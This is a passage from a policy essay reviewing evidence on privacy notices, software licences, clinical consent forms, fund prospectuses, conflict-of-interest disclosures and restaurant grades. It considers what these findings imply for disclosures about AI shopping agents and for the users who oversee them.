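*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) tested privacy notices that followed the drafting advice of lawmakers and interest groups, and short warning boxes that listed only the practices people would least expect. An abstract of an earlier draft, posted in *Privacy Boilerplate* (barnoldlaw, 2015), describes a survey experiment that measured respondents' comprehension and willingness to disclose personal information. None of the techniques left respondents better informed or changed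 their behaviour.

Ben-Shahar was already a prominent critic of mandated disclosure. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, he and Chilton worried that readers would distrust a result the two of them had expected, so they circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data. This makes it harder to suspect them of choosing the analysis to fit the conclusion. However, Ben-Shahar (2017) also testified to Congress that simplified disclosures would not change companies' behaviour either. An experiment on survey respondents can't establish that, because a company may change its conduct before anyone reads what it has to publish.

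Plaut and Bartlett (2011), in *Blind Consent?*, got more encouraging results with a simulated music website, where they varied the agreement that participants had to accept. Participants given a short, readable version understood more of the agreement and rejected it more often. The rejections suggest that some people will act on terms they have understood, contrary to what Marotta-Wurgler found among software shoppers.

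It isn't clear why the two experiments differ. Perhaps respondents gave Ben-Shahar and Chilton's simplified notices no more attention than the long ones, in which case clearer wording had little chance to help. The Behavioural Insights Team ran six online experiments for the British government. Its guide for businesses, *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), lists both shorter terms and simpler language among the techniques with mixed evidence. The team found little or no support for another popular technique, summaries that customers can expand by clicking.

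### Why people don't read, and whether it matters

For most people, reading the terms is not worth the time. The average licence in the software studies takes about ten minutes to read, and that time is worth $5 to someone who values hers at $30 an hour. Suppose one buyer in 100 will lose $200 because of a harsh term. Each buyer's expected loss is then $2, so she would be spending $5 of her time to avoid a $2 loss, even if reading protected her completely. It may not, since she cannot negotiate and competing products may have the same terms.

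Many contracts are much longer than a software licence. *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar, 2022) measured the terms and privacy policies of 70 digital services. Reading both documents would take at least an hour for 57 of the services, and at least two hours for 34. The Canadian telecoms company TELUS had 123,049 words of policies, which would take 10.2 hours to read. *Zuboff Terms of Service* (Mitchell, 2020) quotes an older estimate that a person would need 76 full working days to read every privacy policy they encounter in a year.

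People's behaviour partly fits this account. Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, where they might reasonably suspect unfavourable terms. In a survey of 182 students, Plaut and Bartlett found that non-readers thought the agreements were too long, all alike, irrelevant, or impossible to refuse. These are mostly judgements about whether reading is worth the effort, and more participants read when Plaut and Bartlett's website gave them reason to revise those judgements.

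The rational account is weak because people who don't read the terms have to guess what they contain. Someone who skips NameDrop's terms presumably assumes there is no chance of losing a kidney, and in a sense she is right, because no court would enforce a clause like that. Some people argue more generally that not reading is harmless as long as courts, regulators or the seller's concern for its reputation keep the terms reasonable.

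In an interview with NYU Law Magazine, Marotta-Wurgler described a comparison of more than 500 software contracts, which found that terms buyers could see only after paying were no worse than terms available beforehand. Sellers were apparently not hiding their harshest terms until after the sale. But if almost nobody reads either kind of contract, sellers have little reason to make them different, and both could be fair or both harsh. Marotta-Wurgler says explicitly that her work on readership does not settle whether the terms are unfair.

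Concern for its reputation can push a company to change its terms even when very few people read them, if one of those readers has an audience. In 2009, a consumer blog reported that Facebook had extended its licence to users' posts to include posts they had deleted. More than 38,000 users joined a protest group, and Facebook changed its terms. Bakos and colleagues caution that the risk of bad publicity offers little protection against hundreds of obscure software sellers whose terms no newspaper would cover.

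Unread terms can also harm consumers. Furth-Matzkin, in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, described cases in which a seller lies about a product and the buyer then signs a contract that contradicts the lie. Participants without legal training tended to think the contract would bind the buyer despite the deception. The fine print made people less inclined to sue, complain or warn others. A company could benefit from such a contract because buyers didn't read it until something went wrong.

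### What carries over to an agent's declaration

The closest parallel to a declaration that users accept at installation is a software licence. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* analysed the records of about 2,500 people who installed consumer software and found they spent a median of six seconds on the licence screen. At an ordinary reading speed, that is enough time to read about 25 words. A declaration such as "This agent may spend up to $500 at shops you approve. It often misjudges warranties" would fit, but a user who expects boilerplate may click past it before noticing how short it is.

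Her click would also be poor evidence that she knowingly accepted the risk. *The Duty to Read the Unreadable* (2019) describes how American courts routinely hold consumers to contracts they have not read, under a doctrine called the duty to read. So if the agent buys a coffee machine that can't be returned, the provider might point to the declaration and argue that the user had been told about warranties. If users react as Furth-Matzkin's participants did, some will believe the provider and not complain, and the provider will lose a source of information about its agent's mistakes.

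The comparison with consumer terms is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because users have more to gain from reading disclosures about an agent. A clause about where to bring a lawsuit matters to very few buyers, but an agent's tendency to misread return policies may matter the first time it buys shoes.

The licence studies are also too optimistic a guide to oversight, because they concern a single decision to buy or join, while an overseer has to use the information later. A user who reads in January that her agent is bad at comparing warranties may have forgotten by June, when it proposes a purchase, and by then the provider may have replaced the underlying model. With a permission prompt at the moment of purchase, she wouldn't have to remember, but users can get used to prompts too and stop reading them.

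The informed-minority hypothesis may also work better for deployers than for consumers. A company that buys an agent for 5,000 employees has far more to gain from an hour of reading than someone who buys one copy, and a provider would notice losing its business. If such companies account for more than a fifth of sales, they could in principle pass the 20% threshold from the $100 program despite being a tiny fraction of customers. But the hypothesis requires that the seller cannot treat readers differently from other customers. A provider that negotiates separately with large customers can give them a more tightly restricted agent, or better information about its failures, and leave everyone else with the standard product.

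## Do patients and trial participants understand what they consent to?

Someone usually explains a medical study's consent form to participants, and the decision may affect their health, so they have more help and more reason to pay attention than software users do. Many still misunderstand basic facts about the study they have joined. Getting users to read an agent's declaration would therefore not ensure that they understand it.

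### What a signature proves

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) lists five elements of informed consent. Researchers must disclose the study's purpose, risks, possible benefits and alternatives. The participant must be capable of deciding, understand the information and how it applies to her, and be free from coercion or persuasion. Finally, she must decide whether to take part.

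A signed consent form is evidence of disclosure and records the participant's agreement, but it doesn't show whether she understood the study or felt free to refuse. Even the disclosure may have been minimal. *Understood Consent Versus Informed Consent* cites a survey in which one in seven trial participants said nobody on the research team had gone through the form with them.

In *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017) surveyed 4,229 people who had just signed up for START, an international trial on when to begin HIV treatment. Only 86% said they could have refused to join.

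People can overestimate how well they understand a trial, so asking them whether they understood isn't enough. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) describes a study of 105 Argentine rheumatology patients in which 51% rated their knowledge of their trial as high, but only 14% had a high level of knowledge when tested.

### How much participants understand

Tam and colleagues combined 103 studies that tested participants in real trials, or their parents or guardians. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed 14 studies, all of which used questionnaires. The table shows the average from the first review and the lowest result from the second. Randomisation means chance decides which treatment a participant gets, and a placebo is an inactive treatment used for comparison.

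| What participants should understand | Average share who did (Tam and colleagues) | Lowest share in any study (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska) |
|---|---|---|
| They may withdraw at any time | 76% | 63% |
| Risks and side effects | 67% | 7% |
| Placebo | 53% | 13% |
| Randomisation | 52% | 10% |

Only 55% of participants could name at least one risk. Understanding had not improved over the 30 years that the studies covered.

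Participants best understood their right to leave, which has many everyday equivalents, and least understood the features found only in experiments. If the same holds for agents, people should easily understand a $500 spending limit, since it works like the limit on a bank card. They would probably find it harder to understand a statement that the agent misjudges one warranty in eight.

Measured understanding of randomisation ranged from 10% in one study to 96% in another, partly because the tests differed. Some researchers tested people on the day they consented and others waited up to five years, so a low score may reflect forgetting. In one study that let patients search the form for the answers, everyone in one group identified the risks. With agents, likewise, a clerk who has the declaration on the screen has an easier task than a user who read it six months ago.

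In a newer analysis of 117 studies and 22,118 participants, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put understanding of randomisation at 39%, placebo at 5% and confidentiality at 98%. The earlier review put understanding of confidentiality at 66%. The margin of error for placebo is less than half a percentage point, which is hard to believe when results vary so much between studies. A few large studies probably dominate that average. But both analyses found that randomisation and placebo were understood least, and that ranking is more trustworthy than either set of percentages.

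All but one of the questionnaires that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed tested whether participants remembered what the form had told them. An overseer also has to apply facts to new cases. The test in *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (2025) had 11 true-or-false questions about facts and only one that required an inference, which was whether the person was eligible for the study. That question is the closest to the clerk's task of working out whether a particular order breaks the limit.

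### Taking research for treatment

Some participants can repeat the facts about a trial and still misunderstand what it is for. In 1982, Appelbaum and colleagues interviewed psychiatric patients in trials that assigned treatments at random. Many believed they had received whichever drug was best for them. The team called this the therapeutic misconception. Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, define it as not understanding that the defining purpose of clinical research is to produce generalizable knowledge, whether or not participants benefit.

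A doctor running a trial may have to keep to the protocol when a dose isn't working, whereas an ordinary doctor can raise it. Someone who expects treatment tailored to her will underestimate what she gives up by joining the trial.

Tam and colleagues found that 62% of participants had no therapeutic misconception, so more than a third did. That figure is uncertain because experts disagree about the right answers. At a workshop held by Henderson and colleagues, some thought a trial's purpose is only to help future patients, and others that it can also be to help the patients enrolled. In a survey of oncologists, 20% said the main societal purpose of research was to ensure state-of-the-art therapy for participants.

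Patients interpret new facts through what they already believe about medical care, so listing more facts isn't enough to correct the misconception. In *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) tried to change those beliefs before presenting a trial. They asked 154 patients to consider a hypothetical trial for their own illness, and about half first watched a 12-minute slideshow on why trials use random assignment, fixed doses and blinding. On a 10-to-50 scale, where higher scores mean more misconception, those who watched it averaged about five or six points below the control group's 31.

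A user could make a comparable mistake about an agent. She may know exactly how much it can spend but assume that it chooses whatever is best for her, even though its provider earns a commission from certain shops. A list of the agent's permissions would not correct that assumption.

### Shorter forms and longer conversations

An early review by Flory and Emanuel (2004) found extended conversation the most promising way to improve understanding. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 interventions, all tested in randomised trials. It measured effects as standardised mean differences, so a value of 0.5 means the treated group's average score was half a standard deviation higher than the comparison group's. The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary.

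Simplified or redesigned forms appeared to have a very large effect on understanding (1.73), but the effect was 2.23 in simulated consent and only 0.57 in real trials, where the margin of error included zero. In the 21 comparisons of forms for which Nishimura and colleagues list percentages, the median gain in scores was only three percentage points.

The review puts the effect of extended discussion at 0.53 in its abstract and 1.03 in its results, both statistically significant but based on only four studies. In one of those trials, with 230 cancer patients, adding a phone call from an oncology nurse to the usual procedure raised the average score from 66% to 83%. But talking longer isn't enough by itself, since an extra conversation with the enrolling physician in a different trial barely raised the score (60% to 63%).

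In a much larger test of shorter forms, Grady and colleagues randomly assigned 154 sites in the START trial to use either a standard consent form of 5,927 words or a concise one of 1,821. The concise form did not improve understanding. Randomisation was understood by 80% of people who received it and 82% of those who received the standard form, and both groups had a median total score of 13 out of 16. Fewer people found the concise form too long. About one participant in five enrolled without understanding that chance would decide their treatment, although nearly half of the sites typically spent an hour or more explaining the trial.

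In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) found that people scored higher on comprehension questions after reading shorter forms. The online study asked 334 American adults to imagine being patients and gave each of them one of three forms for the same stroke-prevention trial. Readers of the original 21-page form answered 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for a 14-page version and 69% for a three-page version. Only 31% of those who read the 21-page form could identify the drug's most common risk, compared with 68% of those who read the 14-page version.

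Two differences between the trials may explain their apparently conflicting results. START's participants also talked to staff, who may have made up for a bad form. And the wording of START's concise form was barely simpler, falling from a tenth-grade to a ninth-grade reading level, whereas Emanuel and colleagues cut theirs from nearly eleventh grade to below sixth and added tables and timelines. Clearer writing may well help people who have only the document, like most people who install an agent.

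### Videos, teach-back and language models

Nishimura and colleagues found no reliable gain from multimedia (the estimated gain was 0.30, with a margin of error that included zero). *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (2026) reports a similar result with 884 participants. In each group, between 84% and 87% passed a short test, whether they got text alone or text with an animation or a video of a physician or patient.

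A new format can help much more if people cannot easily read the old one. In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* (2026), researchers gave 91 people with limited English a simulated consent form for cancer treatment. With a bilingual form, 60% understood that the treatment was not meant to cure, compared with 35% with an English-only form.

With teach-back, a doctor checks understanding during the conversation by asking the patient to explain the information in her own words, correcting any mistakes, and asking again. According to *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (2022), interactive methods appear to work better than other formats, particularly with teach-back or feedback. A written quiz can also be used to check understanding. In a 1983 trial with 100 elderly volunteers, people who repeated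 a quiz up to three times until they got everything right scored 89%, against 69% for the control group, though some of them may have learned the answers to that quiz rather than understood the information. In a 2021 survey, only 17% of internal medicine residents said they routinely used teach-back when discharging patients.

Language models make it easy to simplify consent forms, but there is little evidence that patients benefit. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 lowered the median reading level of forms from 15 medical centres from grade 13.9 to 8.9. None of the studies of rewritten forms in that review showed that patients understood more or made better decisions. In a Korean study, a language model made the text on liver surgery more readable, but reviewers rated its descriptions of the risks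 lower than those in the original text.

Letting patients ask questions looks more promising. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (2026) includes a randomised trial in which patients could question GPT-3 about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. These patients understood the risks significantly better than those who went through the usual consent process with a physician, and were about equally satisfied. This fits the older finding on conversation, though a model can also give made-up answers. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (2026) notes that when GPT-4 summarised consent forms for cancer trials, errors appeared where it went beyond the source text.

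### The American summary rule

Since 21 January 2019, consent forms under the Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with human subjects, have had to begin with a "concise and focused" presentation of key information. *How are US institutions implementing the new key information requirement?* explains that this presentation should contain the information most likely to help someone understand the reasons for and against taking part, so that it isn't buried in pages of tables.

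Regulators adopted the rule without knowing whether it would work. Three years after it came into force, *Experimenting with modifications to consent forms in comparative effectiveness research* (2022) described the rule's effect on understanding and enrolment as unknown. Emanuel and colleagues' test of a three-page form is some of the best evidence since, because they adapted the form from a summary template that the US Food and Drug Administration drafted in 2024. On its own, the three-page form did not do significantly better than the 21-page form.

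The rule instead requires a summary at the front of the full form. But Emanuel and colleagues cite earlier research in which people given both a summary and the full form routinely ignored the full form. Most participants then read only the summary, so whoever writes it decides what they will know. A provider that summarised its agent's limits on one screen would have the same control over what users know.

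### Whether better understanding changes decisions

Test scores usually rose without a change in enrolment. Nishimura and colleagues found that enrolment improved or did not change in all but one of the trials that recorded actual enrolment. It fell in the remaining trial, where a uniform procedure ensured that doctors told cancer patients everything and average test scores rose from 62% to 74%. An older review summarised in *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* also found that people tend to consent less often when they get more information and more time to reflect.

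The recent experiments involved only hypothetical trials. Christopher and colleagues found that 52% of patients who watched their slideshow were willing to join, compared with 56% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Willing and unwilling patients had almost identical misconception scores. In the experiment by Emanuel and colleagues, 29% of people given the long form said they were likely to join, compared with 19% for each of the shorter forms, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

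Researchers often present stable enrolment as good news because trials need volunteers, but it is less reassuring for anyone who hopes disclosure will improve decisions. Better understanding may have led some people to join and others to decline, leaving the total unchanged. Or people may decide on other grounds, such as trust in their doctor, and facts about randomisation may hardly matter to them.

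### Testing users before they grant authority

A provider's software could withhold a permission from an agent until the user passes a short test. Unlike a signature, the result would be some evidence of whether she understands the permission. An overseer has to apply a limit as well as remember it, so the test should describe a case and ask what the agent could do without her approval. For example, an agent with a $500 spending limit might find a $480 coffee machine that can't be returned.

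The difficulty with testing people's understanding is the time it takes. Suppose each test takes two minutes. Testing a user on four serious permissions, such as paying from her bank account or signing contracts, would take eight minutes, which is reasonable for something she does once. Testing an employee on 200 permissions would take almost seven hours. If the agent asked for thirty approvals a day, a test before each would take an hour every working day, and people would soon learn to click the right answers without thinking.

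So someone has to choose the few permissions worth a test, and the choice is not always obvious. An agent allowed to make a $20 purchase could empty the account if it can repeat the purchase without limit, even though permission for a single purchase looks trivial.

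## Do investors use prospectuses, and who reads on their behalf?

Investors may not need to understand a prospectus, or even open it, if professionals have read it and their trades have moved the price investors pay. Clinical trial participants have to understand the consent form themselves because the decision is theirs. The stock market is therefore the most promising model for agent declarations that ordinary users will never read.

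### What a prospectus is for

A prospectus describes an investment to potential buyers. A company offering shares to the public uses one to describe its business, finances and risks. A mutual fund, which pools investors' money to buy shares or bonds, uses one to describe its objectives, strategy, risks, fees and past returns. American securities law mostly allows the sale of poor investments as long as the seller describes them honestly, and relies on buyers to refuse them or pay less.

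A full mutual fund prospectus can run to hundreds of pages. *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2011) cites an industry survey in which two-thirds of investors did not read the prospectus before buying. In 2007 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed letting funds send a summary of two to four pages instead, with the full version available on request. It expected the summary to help investors make informed decisions and to make markets more competitive. The SEC later adopted the rule.

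### Shorter prospectuses and the same choices

Beshears and colleagues tested the SEC's proposal within weeks of its publication. They analysed the choices of 186 administrative, clerical and technical staff at Harvard. Each person divided $100,000 of play money among four real share funds and another $100,000 among four real bond funds. Each was promised 0.1% of the final value of one of the two portfolios, or about $100. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive only the full prospectuses, only the summaries, or the summaries with the option to request the full versions.

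Very few people with that option used it. Those who received summaries spent an average of 22.5 minutes on both portfolios, compared with 31.2 minutes for those who received full prospectuses, which is still less than four minutes for each of the eight funds. The two groups' portfolios did not differ significantly in fees or past returns, and the people who received summaries were no more confident in their choices.

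The clearest mistakes involved loads, which are sales charges that a fund takes when an investor buys or sells. Half of the participants were investing for only one month, so they had almost no time to earn the charge back. A fund with a load two percentage points higher than another's would have to outperform it by about 2% in that month, a rate of 27% a year. These participants should have chosen the lowest loads available, but they paid an average of 3%, two percentage points more than necessary, and the summary did not correct this.

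However, the experiment gave participants little reason to be careful. Losing two percentage points on $100,000 of play money, or $2,000, reduced a participant's payment by only $2. If her time was worth $30 an hour, the 8.7 minutes the summary saved were worth more than that. People might examine the charges on their own savings more carefully. But nearly all the participants were college graduates, and they knew more about finance than the average American, so a typical investor might do no better even with more at stake.

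Beshears and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, by Kozup, Howlett and Pagano, in which summary information did affect people's responses. Those summaries were much shorter and compared each fund with similar ones, and people who saw them paid more attention to past performance. But the funds were fictional, and participants only rated how likely they were to invest. The EU's key information document, a summary of at most three pages for many retail investments, also helps people compare products by rating each one's risk from 1 to 7, so the American result from Beshears and colleagues may not apply to it.

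### What investors say they read

The SEC (2012) also published a study, required by the Dodd-Frank Act, of what investors want to know and when. Siegel+Gale's *Investor Research Report* (2012), commissioned by the SEC, surveyed 1,201 investors online about mutual fund prospectuses. Of those who remembered receiving a full prospectus, 56% said they read such documents at least frequently. For summaries, the figure was 62%. Given how much people exaggerated their reading of online terms, both figures are probably too high.

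Investors who rarely or never read the full prospectus most often said it was too complicated (57%), too long (51%) or too boring (44%). Non-readers of the summary made these complaints less often, but 44% still found it too complicated. About a third of the non-readers of each document said they relied on a broker or other adviser. Of all 1,201 investors, 41% named an adviser or broker as their most important source of information, and only 6% named the prospectus.

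Siegel+Gale also tested investors on other financial documents. About 600 read a notice about payments that a brokerage firm receives from the funds it sells. 64% correctly agreed that the firm could receive payments after the initial purchase, but only 33% rejected the statement that it received them only at the time of purchase. So at least 30% judged the first statement correctly but not the second. A provider that tested its users with only the first statement would conclude that most of them had understood.

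Another question described an investor who places orders through a representative at ABC Brokers but receives her statements from XYZ Brokers. Asked which firm held her securities, 37% chose ABC and only 25% correctly chose XYZ. The text they had read did not name the firm that held the securities, so the question partly tested knowledge of the industry. Still, many people evidently assumed that the firm they dealt with was the one responsible. Users could make the same assumption about an agent sold by one company, run on another company's model and funded through a third company's payment service.

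### How professional readers move a price

Suppose a company's shares sell for $10. An analyst at an investment fund learns from the company's annual report that it is about to lose its largest customer, and she calculates that the shares are worth only $9. Her fund sells shares until the price is close to $9, and someone who buys afterwards pays roughly the right amount without having read the report.

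In the software example, more than 20% of buyers had to read the contract before the seller had a reason to improve it. A buyer who reads it only avoids a bad contract for herself. An investor's profit from reading a prospectus increases with the amount she trades, so far fewer readers can correct a share price. If the fund sells 500,000 shares for an average of 50 cents more than they are worth, it gains $250,000, which pays for weeks of reading.

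American disclosure law offers some evidence that investors value mandatory company reports. Companies listed on stock exchanges had been required to publish regular information since 1934, and amendments in 1964 extended this duty to large companies whose shares traded over the counter, through dealers instead of an exchange. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, found that the companies the law affected most had abnormal returns (gains beyond what wider market movements would explain) of about 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply.

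The gain may have come from investors expecting that managers who had to publish their accounts would waste less of the shareholders' money and take less of it for themselves. That would be another example of disclosure changing the discloser's behaviour, and it could have happened even if investors learned nothing surprising from the reports.

Professionals who read prospectuses do little to help the mutual fund investors in the Harvard experiment. A mutual fund sells its shares at the value of its investments, plus any load. Analysts may help ensure that those investments are fairly priced, but they can't push down the share price of a fund that charges too much. An investor who pays a 5.75% load therefore isn't protected by the professionals who noticed that the fund was expensive. She has to read about the fee herself or rely on an adviser.

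### What the professionals miss

Even where a price can respond to disclosure, it may respond slowly. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) searched the complete history of American companies' regular quarterly and annual reports for changes in wording or structure. These changes predicted companies' later profits, news announcements and bankruptcies. But share prices did not react when the altered reports came out, which suggests investors had not noticed the changes.

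An investor could have profited by betting against the companies that changed their reports and buying those that didn't. The best of several versions of this strategy would have earned 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year, after adjusting for risk but before trading costs. Even a much smaller profit would be strange if professionals were reading every report closely, since anyone could have compared the public reports.

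The law may have made the changes harder to spot. Investors can sue a company for leaving out foreseeable problems, which gives companies a strong incentive to include even tiny details (Harvard Magazine, 2019). A sentence about a lost customer can go unnoticed among dozens about events that will probably never happen. A provider that could be sued for any limitation it left out would have the same incentive to write a very long list.

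A share price that takes months to reflect a warning still helps people who buy afterwards, but the clerk with the $640 order needs the relevant fact before the parcel leaves. Software could help by comparing each new version of a declaration with the last and reporting only the differences, for example that an agent that used to buy only from approved shops may now buy from anyone.

Software already reads many company reports, and this affects how companies write them. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found that companies with many machine readers make their reports easier for software to process and avoid words that the software counts as negative. After Loughran and McDonald published one such word list in 2011, these companies cut back on the words in it compared with words that only dictionaries meant for human readers class as negative. This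 suggests that they were responding to the software rather than becoming more positive in general. Audio-analysis software also rated their managers' voices on recorded calls as more positive and excited.

A company can avoid negative words without saying anything false, but software that scores a report by counting those words will then overestimate how well the company is doing. In the published version of their study, Cao and colleagues found that the effect was stronger among companies that needed outside financing or had less reason to fear lawsuits. This suggests that liability discourages some of the manipulation.

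If software rated their agents' declarations, providers would have similar reasons to word them for a high rating. They could describe an agent's trouble with warranties as "an area of ongoing improvement", and a program that searched for words like "error" or "fails" would miss it. A maximum spend of $500 is much harder to phrase flatteringly, especially if the declaration has a field that accepts only a number.

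### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Many investors rely on an adviser to read for them, but the adviser may earn a commission on what she recommends. The usual remedy is to make her disclose the commission so that clients can discount her advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that this disclosure can leave clients worse off than if they had been told nothing.

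In these experiments, a client estimates the value of something, such as a jar of coins or a house, with the help of an adviser who knows more about it. Some advisers earn more when the client's estimate is too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave more inflated advice than those who did not. Clients who heard the disclosure discounted the advice, but by too little.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $24 and the client subtracts $1 to be safe, so her estimate of $23 is $3 too high. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $28 and the client, now more suspicious, subtracts $3, so her estimate of $25 is $5 too high. She would have had to subtract at least $5 to end up no worse off than without disclosure.

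Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. One is strategic, in that an adviser who expects the client to discount her advice inflates it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which an adviser who has warned the client feels entitled to give more biased advice. The researchers still favoured transparency, as long as nobody treated it as a substitute for removing the conflict.

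Clients may also find it awkward to act on a disclosed conflict. In experiments that Sah and colleagues published in 2013, disclosure could reduce people's trust in the advice while increasing the pressure they felt to follow it. Patients and customers rarely seek a second opinion, partly because it takes time and money and partly because they don't want to insult their adviser, which is probably less of a worry for someone using an AI shopping agent.

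Later researchers have asked whether these results hold outside the laboratory, where advisers care about their reputations. Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) review the conflicting evidence in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and argue that these experiments often made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. Real doctors and financial advisers may believe their own biased advice, which makes it hard for clients to judge how much to discount it. Cain was defending a result he had helped to discover, but the objection is reasonable,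 and disclosure won't help many patients if it works only when the lie is obvious.

The closest case among agents is a shopping agent whose provider takes commission from certain shops. A notice such as "We may earn commission on some purchases" gives the user a reason to be suspicious but doesn't show her how suspicious to be. If the agent recommends a $480 coffee machine, she doesn't know whether an impartial agent would have chosen a $300 one. The people who decide how the agent ranks products might also feel morally licensed by the notice to favor those shops, though the software itself presumably doesn't. A duty of loyalty would address the bias itself by requiring the agent to put its user's interests first.

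Ordinary warnings about an agent's abilities could create the same temptation. A provider that has disclosed that its agent often misjudges warranties may feel less obliged to fix the problem. None of these experiments tested that, and the embarrassment of publishing the fault could equally push the provider to fix it.

### Which of these conditions hold for agents

Professional reading of disclosures works in the stock market, as far as it does, because companies report in a standard format and face lawsuits if they mislead investors. Readers can also make money from what they find, and the share price passes their conclusions on to everyone else. Disclosure about AI agents carries some of the same liability, but there is little standard reporting, little profit for readers, and little that works like a share price.

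A legislature could fairly easily set a standard format for disclosures about agents. Cohen and colleagues could compare reports across the whole market because American companies file the same kinds of annual and quarterly reports. No equivalent exists for agents, so Staufer and colleagues had to assemble their survey from whatever each company had published, and more than half of the fields on safety and evaluation were empty. A law that prescribed those fields would at least make the gaps obvious.

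The Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive claims already creates some liability. Private lawsuits are a weaker threat here than in the stock market. Investors who sue over a misleading report may together have lost millions, whereas a user whose agent bought the wrong coffee machine has lost a few hundred dollars and is unlikely to hire a lawyer.

It is less clear who would be paid to read disclosures about AI agents. Large corporate customers, and insurers that would cover the losses, have good reason to study an agent's failures but little reason to share what they learn. Investment funds reveal part of what they know whenever they trade, even if they would prefer to keep it secret, but when a company quietly rejects an agent, other customers learn nothing. Certifiers and rating bodies could publish their findings if someone paid for the work.

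An agent's price is also a poor guide to its faults. A subscription costs the same whether or not an expert has found that the agent misreads return policies, so in this respect an agent is more like a mutual fund than a share. If the provider is a listed company, its share price may fall when the fault comes out, but that protects people who buy the shares, not the agent's users. Insurance premiums could be a better guide. If insurers charged deployers more to cover agents with worse records, even a deployer that had read nothing would have a reason to choose a safer agent.

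All of this could work only for facts that are the same for every customer, such as the tasks a particular version of an agent does badly. A customer's $500 spending limit applies only to her agent, so no analyst could earn anything by studying it. The shop that receives the $640 order still has to check the limit itself.

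## When has a disclosure mandate changed what people or firms do?

Restaurants, water suppliers, factories and payday borrowers all seem to have changed their behaviour in response to disclosure. But the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reviewed evidence on loans, medical consent and privacy policies, and concluded that lawmakers should abandon mandated disclosure. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they suggest that it may be "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law".

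### The case against mandates

*TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a review of the book, summarizes its argument that most people would rather not make complicated, unfamiliar decisions, so a law that sends them more information adds to the work they are trying to avoid. In one study, half of the patients wanted their doctor to choose their treatment. In another, employees typically spent less than an hour on their retirement portfolio.

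Notices also compete for readers' attention. A typical American mortgage closing involves 49 disclosure documents, and a fiftieth would take some attention away from the others. A lawmaker who asks only whether her own notice would be useful will overlook this effect.

Some scholars, including Oren Bar-Gill, want to cut disclosures down to what people have the patience to read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that such simplification can last. Legislators like mandates because they seem harmless and cost the government very little, and the next scandal tends to bring demands for more disclosure. Congress simplified its loan disclosures in 1980, twelve years after introducing them, and the same complaints returned after the financial crisis.

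Some decisions also remain complicated even when the notice is short. The annual percentage rate (APR) expresses the cost of a loan as one number, but a borrower still has to decide whether lower monthly payments are worth paying more interest in total.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider judge a disclosure by whether readers understand their choice well enough to make it carefully. That is a fair test of a consent form, but a disclosure about restaurant hygiene can lead diners to avoid a dirty restaurant, or its owner to clean the kitchen, without anyone understanding the choice that well.

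### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. The county had inspected restaurants' hygiene for years, and a month after the broadcast it voted to make them show customers their latest result on a card in the window. The card showed an A for 90 points or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and the score itself for anything lower.

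*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before restaurants displayed hygiene grade cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had no effect on its revenue. Once display became mandatory, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average one. It rose by 0.7% for those with a B and fell by about 1% for those with a C. Inspection scores rose by 5.3%.

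Jin and Leslie also reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-related illness, which made the cards famous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found a different explanation for the fall. Shortly before the cards were introduced, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs from a single ranch.

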